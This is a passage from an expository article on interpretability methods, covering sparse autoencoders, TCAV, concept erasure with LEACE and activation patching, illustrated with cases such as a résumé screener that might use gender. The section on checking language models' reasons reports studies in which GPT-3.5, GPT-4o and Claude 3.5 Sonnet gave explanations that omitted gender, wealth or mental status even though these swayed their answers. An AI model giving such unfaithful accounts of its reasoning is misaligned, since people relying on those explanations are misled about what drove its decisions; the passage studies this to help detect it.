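All these methods start from a concept that someone has already chosen. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need one. It is a second network that learns to copy activations, using a long list of features of which only a few can be active at once. An encoder computes the feature values *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on from the activation, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

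*a* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction that belongs to one feature. Someone then has to work out what each feature stands for, usually by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

Each feature has one direction in the encoder and another in the decoder. Fel and colleagues recommend using the encoder direction to detect a concept and the decoder direction to specify how a model may use it. Their reason is the same as for preferring the difference of means to a probe.

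The main advantage of sparse autoencoders is that they can reveal concepts nobody thought to label. Fel and colleagues used one to look for shortcuts in recognising pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, from chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to recognise the drain instead of the disease. Their autoencoder represented each activation, a list of 768 numbers, using at most 64 of its 12,288 features. They kept the 120 features that best separated X-rays with and without the disease, then showed a language model the five X-rays that activated each feature most.

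One prompt to the language model called for tubes and drains. Another called only for cues that were not themselves evidence of the disease, without mentioning drains. With the second prompt, the model still picked out drains, along with electrode leads, text printed on the image and image borders.

The researchers used the chosen features to sort X-rays into those that probably contained such a cue and those that probably did not. They computed eight directions from the differences between the two groups, then checked them against the difference of means for "drain", computed from drain labels. The eight directions captured 0.98 of that difference's length, whereas eight random directions would typically capture about 0.1. This is good evidence that the features detected the drain. The method still relied partly on labels, because the researchers had used drain labels to choose a balanced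 set of X-rays to sort.

When labels are available, sparse autoencoders have a weaker record. Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams found different features in the same model, and that a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. Attempts to use the features for practical tasks such as lie detection "generally failed to outperform simpler methods". This is a blogger's summary, not a measurement, but the result is plausible. A probe learns the chosen concept directly, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce activations, which it can do accurately even if it spreads the concept over several features. An engineer who has labels should therefore try a probe and a difference of means first.

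### Concepts that need several dimensions

A single direction is sometimes too simple to represent a concept. *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with Lee Sharkey of Goodfire, describes networks that represent the days of the week in a plane, where a rotation turns each day into the next.

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). The change from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding the same change to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.21), which is outside the circle and far from Friday at (−0.90, −0.43). So no single change can be added to every day to get the next one. A linear probe can still detect any particular day, because each day lies further out in its own direction than the other six. An excellent probe for "Tuesday" therefore doesn't guarantee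 that there is a direction that changes the day correctly.

Concepts in images can also need several dimensions. In another episode, *Thinking in Silico*, the podcast describes a "rabbit" feature that covers a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. With a penalty on only one of these dimensions, the classifier could still use the others to recognise rabbits.

The chest X-rays provide some evidence that this matters. Fel and colleagues started with the difference of means and added the directions in which the differences between paired X-rays varied most. Penalising eight directions gave better worst-group accuracy than penalising one, even when they used the drain labels. They suggest that the extra directions may capture differences in the drain's side, position and course, or other cues that accompany the disease. Each test group had only 25 patients, so one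 patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

### Whether single neurons are enough

Finding concepts would be much easier if each neuron, a single unit of the network, represented one concept. For years, most researchers thought that neurons in large models responded to too many different concepts for this to be the case. A common explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

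On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire challenged this view in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped establish the view, partly with the example of a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cats and cars. He now thinks this neuron detects a V shape that a cat's face and the front of a car share. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and foxes' faces, and that rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

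He uses "recursive generalization" for the general pattern in which a neuron starts with one meaning and then gains related ones. The newsletter thezvi quotes his example of a language-model neuron that detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

Cammarata's preliminary audit covered Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. He counted each neuron's positive and negative responses separately and estimated that about 90% had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and he could not yet explain 2% to 4%. In the older model GPT-2 XL, he found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. In 2023, he could interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

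What counts as one meaning is a larger source of uncertainty than sampling error, since a sample of 500 gives a margin of error of only about four percentage points. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still seem to him to have mixed meanings. thezvi adds that the two figures in the rise from 1.7% to 90% are not directly comparable. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and a technical companion paper is still to come.

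Looking at individual neurons also can't establish whether a network uses superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons can have several meanings without it. Suppose that a layer has two neurons, and that one concept moves its activation along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, even though there are as many neurons as concepts. A linear probe can separate the two concepts perfectly, but someone inspecting one neuron at a time would find only a mixture.

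Even if most neurons have one main job, the concepts in a specification may not match those jobs. Cammarata expects a concept like "deception" to consist of many smaller parts, and he thinks mapping the whole network may be easier than finding such a concept directly. Nanda doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture, since a harmless-looking neuron may play a different role in combination with others. An engineer could use a neuron labelled "woman" to detect gender after testing it on new résumés. But a rule that gender must not affect the score would also have to cover every other neuron that carries information about gender.

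## Testing for use by changing inputs, measuring sensitivity and removing the concept

A probe can show that a résumé screener encodes gender, but to learn whether the screener uses it, a tester has to change something and see whether the output changes too. Three common tests do this, listed here from the least access to the most:

1. *Editing the input* needs only the ability to submit inputs and read outputs, so outsiders can do it.
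2. *Measuring sensitivity* along a concept direction needs the activations and the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each number in the activation.
3. *Removing the concept* needs the ability to alter activations while the network is running.

### Editing the concept in the input

The most direct test compares a model's outputs on pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, call the average difference the causal concept effect. For a concept *C* that is either present (1) or absent (0), and a model output *f*, it is:

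effect = E[*f* | do(*C* = 1)] − E[*f* | do(*C* = 0)]

E stands for the average, and "do" means setting the concept's value and leaving everything else unchanged. This is different from comparing inputs that happen to have the concept with inputs that don't. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a bicycle classifier whose photographs often show cars and bicycles together. Photographs with cars would get higher "bicycle" scores on average, even if editing out the cars changed none of the scores.

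They measured this gap using images of a single coloured bar. They trained small networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and varied how often the bars in each class were red rather than green. Because they had drawn the images themselves, they could recolour any bar and compute the effect exactly.

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | Difference in output between red and green bars | Effect of changing the colour |
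|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 1% | 1.00 | 0.58 |

The network in the first row ignores colour. Its outputs for red and green bars still differ by 0.21, because more of the red bars are horizontal.

Most photographs are harder to edit than coloured bars, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce images with a chosen class and concept. When the model generated both images of a pair from scratch, the estimates were close to the truth (0.44 instead of 0.39 for the network in the second row). But when it re-created an existing image in the other colour, the estimate for the same network was only 0.04. A tester who relied on those edits would have concluded that the network barely used colour.

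Two controls catch some faulty edits. Changing the class itself should have a large effect, and changing something unrelated to the task should have almost none. On images of coloured digits, Goyal and colleagues measured an effect of 0.152 for changing the digit, out of a maximum of about 0.2, and 0.003 for changing a dummy concept assigned at random. Failing either control suggests that the estimate is badly wrong, but an estimate can pass both and still be wrong. A language model that samples its answers at random needs a third control, running the unedited input twice to see how much the outputs differ without an edit.

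### Effects that cancel out

An average can hide a concept's effect. Suppose a tester changes the applicant from a man to a woman on 100 résumés, half for nursing jobs and half for engineering jobs. The network's score rises by 0.10 on every nursing résumé and falls by 0.10 on every engineering résumé, so the average change is zero.

mean effect = (50 × 0.10 − 50 × 0.10) / 100 = 0

mean absolute effect = (50 × 0.10 + 50 × 0.10) / 100 = 0.10

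The mean effect is zero although gender changed every score. To check a rule that gender must not affect the output, the tester should therefore use the mean absolute effect or the share of pairs whose scores differ by more than the tolerance. The mean effect still shows whether women do worse overall. Random variation also makes the absolute effect positive, so the tester should compare it with the absolute difference between two runs on the same unedited résumés.

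*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) defines an "absolute causal concept effect" that averages the changes first and then takes the size of the average, so it would also be zero for the 100 résumés.

### Edits written by people

CEBaB is a collection of restaurant reviews, edited by people, that lets researchers test whether a model uses a concept. Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. They paid crowdworkers to rewrite each one so that a single aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) became positive, negative or unmentioned. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers then labelled the aspects in each text, and five rated it from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits that aimed at a particular label, most workers gave that label.

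The researchers trained BERT to predict the star rating and measured how much its predictions moved when one aspect went from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Change in people's ratings | Change in BERT's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that the model captured the real effects. That seems right for food and noise, but service affected the model's ratings by almost half a star more than it affected people's. Part of that gap may come from averaging over different sets of reviews.

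Their main purpose was to grade other methods of explaining models. Each method had to predict how the model's output would change when an aspect changed, and the researchers compared its prediction with the actual change. The best method overall was a simple baseline that looked for a different review with the same aspect labels as the edited one and used the model's output on that review. Most published methods did worse, including the sensitivity measure TCAV. But the baseline had an advantage, since it used predicted labels for every aspect and information about which change to predict, and TCAV used neither. The results also come from one task, predicting the sentiment of reviews.

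Even careful human edits can change more than the intended concept. One edit in CEBaB changes "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" to "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and is labeled as changing ambiance from negative to unmentioned. The majority rating went from one star to five, which clearly reflects more than the ambiance. Edits like this make a concept's effect look larger than it is. An edit that leaves traces of the old value, like the women's football club on the résumé, makes the effect look smaller.

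### Checking the reasons a language model gives

The same kind of edit can show whether a language model's explanations mention the concepts that affected its answers. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was more qualified to be a nurse. In 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender, even though gender affected its choices.

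To study this across many questions, Matton and colleagues computed two numbers for each concept in a question:

- The *causal effect* is how much the model's distribution of answers shifts when the concept changes. They measured it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so opposite shifts can't cancel out.
- The *explanation-implied effect* is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as a reason.

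They defined faithfulness as the correlation between these two numbers across the concepts in a question. GPT-4o identified the concepts, wrote the edited questions and judged which concepts each explanation cited. They collected 50 answers to each question and pooled the results with a statistical model, assuming that similar concepts have similarly large effects.

The faithfulness of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 on questions designed to reveal social bias, and from 0.30 to 0.50 on medical exam questions. GPT-3.5 scored highest on both, but the ranking is uncertain because each task had only 30 questions and the models' 90% intervals overlapped widely. All three models are at least two years old.

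The individual questions are more informative than the scores. One described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was "generally incompetent". GPT-4o almost always answered that this could not be determined, and in their explanations the GPT models cited the question's ambiguity. When the researchers removed the information about the men's wealth, GPT-4o frequently chose the man who was asking for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. Wealth had a large effect (0.64), but none of GPT-4o's explanations mentioned it. Matton and colleagues think safety training had taught the model to avoid choosing when a question mentions social identity.

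In a medical case, the patient's mental status had the largest effect (0.32) of any concept on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

Even when the correlation is high, a model's explanations can leave out a concept that affects its answers. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the bake-sale question, but wealth appeared in only 2% of its explanations, although it had an effect of 0.28. Anyone checking for a forbidden concept should therefore look at that concept's effect and how often the explanations mention it. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, used a different kind of check and found that faithfulness depends on the type of explanation, the model and the task. They conclude that people should not trust such explanations in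 general.

### Measuring sensitivity along a concept direction

Some concepts are hard to edit convincingly in an input. If a tester has examples of the concept and access to the network's insides, the network's sensitivity to a concept direction offers another test. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the best-known version, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", a tester does the following:

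1. Train a linear probe to separate the activations of striped images from those of random images, and take the probe's direction *v*.
2. For each zebra image *x*, with activation *a*, compute how fast the zebra score *h* rises as the activation moves along *v*. This is the directional derivative *S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*.
3. Compute the share of zebra images for which it is positive:

TCAV score = (number of zebra images with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of zebra images)

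A score near 1 means moving towards "striped" usually raises the zebra score, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect. Even a meaningless set of images produces some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random images. They accept a result only if a t-test shows that the average score differs from 0.5. Yeh and colleagues describe another control, which compares the score with those of "concepts" made from random images.

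Kim and colleagues checked the method on networks that could use either of two concepts. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of the data that differed in how often the caption matched the picture. To find out which networks relied on captions, they tested all four on pictures without captions. The TCAV scores closely matched the results, including for cabs, where all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption.

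TCAV also helped explain why a model that graded diabetic eye disease often graded mild cases as moderate. It gave a high score for mild disease to a kind of aneurysm that is more typical of moderate disease. A doctor who saw this wanted the model to give these aneurysms less weight in mild cases.

### What the TCAV score misses

The TCAV score counts how often the derivative is positive and ignores its size. If the derivative is 0.001 for nine zebra images and −5 for the tenth, the score is 9/10 = 0.9, which suggests that the concept strongly supports the class. But the average derivative is (9 × 0.001 − 5)/10 ≈ −0.5, because the concept has almost no effect on nine images and counts strongly against the class on the tenth. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends only on the sign and that a different measure could account for size.

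A derivative of exactly zero doesn't count as positive. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) points out that a concept with no influence can therefore get a score of 0, the same as a concept that always counts against the class.

Derivatives also describe only small changes. For example, a class score might be 1 when the concept's strength is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. For an image with a strength of 1, the derivative is zero, although removing the concept would reduce the score to 0. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, criticise TCAV for this limitation and for assuming that a single direction can represent a concept.

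They also raise the problem of a class that depends on exactly one of two concepts being present. If *x* and *y* are the strengths of the two concepts, a network could compute the class score as *x* + *y* − 2*xy*. The derivative with respect to *x* is 1 − 2*y*, which is 1 for images with only the first concept and −1 for images with only the second. If both kinds of image are equally common, the TCAV score for the first concept is 0.5, which looks neutral even though adding or removing that concept always changes the answer.

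The most serious false positives come from correlated concepts. In the experiment with coloured bars, Goyal and colleagues also trained a network on data where 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars were red. With enough training data the network learned to ignore colour, so the true effect was zero, but colour got a TCAV score of 1.0. They suspect that the correlation between colour and orientation caused the error. A colour direction fitted to such images could easily represent orientation in part, and moving along it would then change the network's answer. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes the same weakness more generally, as a score that includes the contribution of correlated concepts.

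The direction can also cause a false negative. In the earlier two-number example, an output of *c* + 2*n* depended on the concept *c* but had zero sensitivity along the probe's direction. Using balanced examples and the difference of means addresses both problems, at least in simple cases.

### Whether the scores are stable

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how much the results depend on which random images the tester draws. They proved, under fairly mild conditions, that the variance of the concept direction falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random images. They found the same pattern in experiments on images, text and tables. But the TCAV score may stay unstable no matter how many images the tester uses. If an image's derivative is close to zero, a tiny change in the concept direction can flip the derivative's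 sign and change whether the image is counted. They warn that a tester could get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Averaging the score over *s* independent runs reduces its variance in proportion to 1/*s*.

Schnoor and colleagues propose a smoother score that replaces each yes-or-no vote with Φ(α*S*), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. A derivative near zero counts as about 0.5, a large positive one as about 1 and a large negative one as about 0. Increasing α makes the change sharper, and a very large α gives the original score back. For the ten zebra images above, α = 1 gives a score of about 0.45 instead of 0.9. This is a clear improvement, but no single image can lower the score by more than its own vote, so the average derivative is still worth reporting alongside it.

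Choosing a different layer can reverse the result. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) found that the concept "cross" appeared to support a class at one layer of a network and count against it at the next. It suggests this happens because each layer's direction captures a different part of the concept. Testers should therefore report every layer they tested, not only the one that gave the clearest result.

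### Removing the concept from the activations

If a network uses a concept, removing the concept from its activations should change the output. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) used this idea to test the language model BERT. They removed a property such as part of speech from BERT's activations and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words.

To remove a property they used iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues had published the year before. It works in rounds:

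1. Train a linear probe for the concept and take its direction *w*, scaled to length 1.
2. Replace each activation *a* with *a* − (*a* · *w*)*w*, so that this probe can no longer tell the activations apart.
3. Train a new probe on the result and repeat until a probe does no better than guessing.

*Amnesic Probing* found that a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much the model depended on that property. For example, a probe could read phrase boundaries from the activations, but removing that information barely affected word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information harmed word prediction much more.

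For a yes-or-no concept, each round deletes one direction, along with anything else that varies along it. For a property with many values, such as part of speech, each round deletes about one direction per value, so the whole process could remove hundreds of BERT's 768 dimensions. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *LEACE*, whose name stands for least-squares concept erasure. For a concept that is either present or absent, their formula is:

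*r*(*a*) = *a* − [*w* · (*a* − *ā*) / (*w* · *v*)] *v*

Here *ā* is the average activation, *v* is the difference of means, and *w* = Σ⁻¹*v* is the direction of the best least-squares probe. The formula measures how much of the concept is present along *w*, then subtracts that amount along *v*, the direction in which the concept moves the activation. No other linear correction with the same guarantee makes a smaller average squared change to the activations.

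The layer from the earlier example, whose activation is (*c* + *n*, *n*), shows how the methods differ. Assume the concept *c* is 1 in half the examples and 0 in the rest.

| Activations | Value | Output *a*₁ + *a*₂, which uses *c* | Output *a*₂, which ignores *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (*c* + *n*, *n*) | *c* + 2*n* | *n* |
| After one round of nullspace projection | (*n* + *c*/2, *n* + *c*/2) | *c* + 2*n* | *n* + *c*/2 |
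| After two rounds | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| After LEACE | (*n* + 1/2, *n*) | 2*n* + 1/2 | *n* |

One round of projection leaves the first output unchanged and makes the second depend on the concept, which is the opposite of what a test should show. Two rounds remove everything, so both outputs seem to use the concept. LEACE removes *c* from the first output and leaves the second unchanged.

### What LEACE guarantees

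After LEACE, the average activation is the same for inputs with the concept as for inputs without it. Belrose and colleagues prove that, as a result, no linear reader can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, which gives the same answer for every activation. This holds for any convex loss, including squared error and the log loss used to train logistic probes.

The proof starts with the inputs that have the concept. Because the reader is linear, its average score on them equals its score for their average activation. If the loss is convex, giving each of these inputs the average score makes the average loss no higher than giving them their separate scores. The same is true for inputs without the concept, and both groups have the same average score. So a constant prediction does at least as well as the linear reader.

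The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy, which isn't a convex loss. Suppose that, after erasure, one number in the activation is 1 for 90% of inputs with the concept and −9 for the other 10%. Among inputs without the concept, it is −1 for 90% and 9 for the other 10%. Both averages are zero, so the guarantee holds. But a reader that predicts the concept whenever the number is positive is right 90% of the time.

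It also holds exactly only for the data the engineer used to compute the averages and covariances, and only at the layer where the engineer applied the formula. Nonlinear readers may still recover the concept, which also matters if training continues after the erasure.

### Controls for removal

Damaging a network's activations in almost any way can make it perform worse. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed the same number of random directions and compared the drops in accuracy. If accuracy falls from 94% to 80% after removing the concept and from 94% to 92% after removing random directions, then 12 of the 14 points lost are specific to the concept's directions.

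This control can be too lenient, because activations usually vary less along a random direction than along one a probe found. A stricter version would choose random directions along which activations vary about as much as they do along the probe's. As a second control, Elazar and colleagues removed the property, gave the model the correct labels for it, and retrained the later layers. If performance recovers, the model was probably missing that property and not other information deleted with it.

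### Removing too much or too little

Removing more than the concept can produce a false positive. If water birds mostly appear on water in the examples, the difference of means for "water" also contains part of the difference between water birds and other birds. Erasing that direction could reduce the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the bird. Abraham and colleagues also note that interventions on activations can produce states that the network would never reach on real inputs. The later layers may then make errors unrelated to the concept.

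Removing a concept can give a false negative if some of the concept remains. Suppose a number in the activation is 1 or −1, equally often, when the concept is present, and 0 when it is absent. The number averages 0 in both cases, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but a later layer can recover the concept perfectly by squaring the number. A language model may also keep the concept in the activations for other words and copy it back at a later layer.

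Later layers can also compensate for a removal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) disabled one attention layer of a language model at a time (attention layers move information between words) and found that another layer often contributed more to the answer as a result. Suppose one layer contributes 3 points to the score of the right answer and a later layer contributes 1. If disabling the first makes the second contribute 3, the total falls only from 4 to 3, so the first layer seems to contribute 1 point instead of 3. McGrath and colleagues found the effect even in models trained without dropout, which switches units off during training and so might teach a network to cope with missing parts.

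To detect compensation, a tester can hold the later layers at their original values and measure the removed part's direct contribution separately. To test whether the model uses a concept anywhere, it makes more sense to erase the concept at every layer, which Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. This makes it harder for later layers to restore the concept but also increases the total damage, so the random-removal control should cover every layer too.

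Canby and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods*, developed a way to measure both kinds of error. They call an intervention *complete* if it fully changes the network's representation of the target concept, and *selective* if it leaves other concepts alone. Both terms have other meanings elsewhere: the completeness score that Yeh and colleagues describe concerns a list of concepts, and Hewitt and Liang's selectivity concerns a probe. Canby and colleagues measure both properties with separate probes and combine them in their harmonic mean, which they call reliability:

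reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 has a reliability of only 0.45. Every method tested in the study traded completeness against selectivity. More complete and reliable methods also had a greater effect on the models' behaviour, so a weak effect may be due to a weak intervention. Methods that removed a concept were almost always less reliable than methods that changed it to another value, which is a reason to prefer swap tests where they are possible.

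### Reading the results

When the tests disagree, a well-made edit to the input should usually count most, because use is defined by what happens when only the concept changes. The other two tests are more useful for finding where the network uses the concept, or when nobody can make a convincing edit.

| Test | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the input | The output depends on something the edit changed. This is the concept only if nothing else changed with it. | The model does not noticeably use the concept on the inputs tested, if the edits fully changed it and the tester checked absolute effects. |
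| Measuring sensitivity | Small moves along the chosen direction change the output. The direction may partly represent a correlated concept. | Small moves along this direction have no consistent effect. The model may still use the concept through another direction, or respond only to larger changes. |
| Removing the concept | Later layers use something that the removal deleted, if the loss clearly exceeds the loss from random removal. | Later layers can manage without what the removal deleted. They may be using a remaining trace of the concept or compensating for its loss. |

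## Testing for use by swapping concept values between inputs

After a removal, a network may be in a state that no real input would produce. A swap test instead gives part of the activation the value it has on another input. It also makes a sharper prediction, because the output should change to one particular answer and not just get worse. Researchers call the swap an *interchange intervention*, or activation patching. It has four steps:

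1. Run the network on a *source* input and record the part of the activation thought to hold the concept.
2. Run the network on a *base* input, and replace the same part with the recorded value.
3. Let the later layers finish the calculation.
4. Compare the output with the one the hypothesis predicts.

For the résumé screener, the base could be a man's résumé and the source a woman's. If the copied part holds gender and nothing else, the man's score should become the score his résumé would get if only its gender were edited.

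### Adding three numbers

Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and a researcher suspects that it first computes *S* = *a* + *b*. On the base input (1, 2, 3) it outputs 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), *S* is 9. If part of a middle layer holds *S*, copying that part from the source run into the base run should change the output to 9 + 3 = 12.

One success is weak evidence, because other hypotheses can predict the same number.

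| What the copied part holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (7, 1, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 12 | 11 |
| *a* + *c* | 12 | 14 |
| *b* + *c* | 12 | 7 |
| *a* alone | 9 | 12 |
| *a* + *b* + *c* | 15 | 13 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

All three partial sums predict 12 with the first source, but their predictions differ with the second. Researchers therefore need to choose input pairs for which the rival hypotheses make different predictions.

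### Causal abstraction and the accuracy score

The hypothesis about *S* is a small algorithm with inputs, an intermediate variable and an output. An *alignment* matches each of its variables to a part of the network and translates activation values into values of the variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define when such an algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network. Writing τ for the translation, the condition for every input *x* and every intervention *i* is:

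τ(network on *x* after *i*) = algorithm on τ(*x*) after τ(*i*)

Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then making the matching change in the algorithm.

Real networks rarely meet this condition exactly, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*:

accuracy = (swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's) / (swaps tried)

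If *a*, *b* and *c* are single digits, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs, so a researcher would normally test a sample. If 800 of 1,000 sampled swaps give the predicted sum, the accuracy is 80%.

A network can give the correct output for every input and still score below 100% on a swap test. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that correctly computes "*p* and *q*" for all four combinations of true and false. Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs, and the algorithm it is compared with has two variables to swap, which gives 32 swaps. The network produced the wrong output on six of them, for an accuracy of 26/32, or 81.25%.

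### What a score of 80% leaves open

A swap that doesn't change the output counts as a success whenever the hypothesis predicts no change. If half the pairs are of this kind, a score of 80% could mean 100% on those pairs and only 60% on the pairs where the output should change. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) balanced the two kinds of pair in one of the tasks in *MIB*, their benchmark for such methods. Reporting a separate score for each kind is more informative than balancing them.

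The average also doesn't show which inputs the hypothesis fails on. Suppose the adding network uses *S* only when *c* is below 8 and adds the numbers in some other way when *c* is 8 or 9. The hypothesis is then right for 80% of base inputs. A network where every swap had a 20% chance of failing would get the same score. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) separates these cases by trying swaps between all pairs in a sample and linking two inputs if the swap works in both directions. Clusters of linked inputs show where the hypothesis holds, and the remaining inputs show where it needs revising.

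### Learning which part to swap

The early swap tests copied whole neurons, which fails when a concept is spread over several of them. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with another network that computes "*p* and *q*", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Its two neurons are:

*h*₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q*

*h*₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*

The network outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. Suppose the base input has *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, and the source input has both equal to 1. Copying *p* from the source to the base should make the output "true". But copying *h*₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output is still "false", because each neuron mixes the two variables. Rotating the activation by 20 degrees separates them, since 0.94*h*₁ + 0.34*h*₂ = *p*. Copying this rotated coordinate and rotating back gives *h*₁ = 0.60 and *h*₂ = 1.28, which add up to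 1.88, so the output is "true".

*Distributed alignment search* finds such a rotation by training. A researcher chooses a layer and a number of dimensions *k*, and starts with a random rotation. For each training pair, the program rotates both activations, copies *k* coordinates from the source to the base, rotates the modified base activation back and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation to bring the output closer to the algorithm's prediction. The network's weights stay fixed, whereas interchange intervention training changes them using a similar objective.

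Geiger and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on two tasks. In one, a small network judged whether two pairs of items were both equal or both unequal, and they hypothesised that it first compared the items within each pair. In the other, a language model judged whether one sentence implied another that differed by one word, and the hypothesised variable was whether the original word implied its replacement, as "dog" implies "mammal". But the subspace for this variable could be split into one part for each word, so the model had stored the two words rather than the relation between them. The equality network's subspaces could not be split like this.

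The adding network shows why this check matters. Suppose a layer stores (*a*, *b*, *c*), and the next layer adds all three at once. Copying the coordinate along (1, 1, 0) from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) gives (4, 5, 3), and the output is 12. This works for every pair, so the hypothesis scores 100% although the network never computes *a* + *b* as a separate step. But copying *a* alone gives (4, 2, 3) and an output of 9, which would be impossible if the layer held only *S* and *c*.

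### The Alpaca experiment

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to Alpaca, an early instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. The paper also extended the method so that training chose the number of dimensions. Alpaca had to say "yes" if a price lay between two limits and "no" otherwise, and it was right 85% of the time. The paper tested four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly.

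| Hypothesised intermediate step | Best accuracy | Approximate accuracy with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower limit, and is it below the upper one? (two variables) | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Both limits stored as one interval | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks the price against each limit. The first hypothesis is a coarser version of the second, so both can score highly. Wu and colleagues rejected the hypotheses in the last two rows, yet these still scored about 70%, so partial scores can mislead. All four figures are the best across many layers and word positions, so they are somewhat higher than typical results.

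### Benchmark results

Mueller and colleagues compared distributed alignment search with other ways of choosing what to swap. One of their tasks is two-digit addition, with a variable for whether a one is carried. For "17 + 25", the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. Copying a carry of 0 from "30 + 47" should change the answer to 32.

The table gives accuracies in per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

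| What the swap copies | Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | Continent of a city | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace from distributed alignment search | 77 (91) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 66 (73) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| The whole activation | 46 (68) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

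Distributed alignment search did best overall, as expected, since it was the only method that used the hypothesis to construct its features. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. The low scores for the carry are harder to interpret. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not compute a carry, or may encode it nonlinearly.

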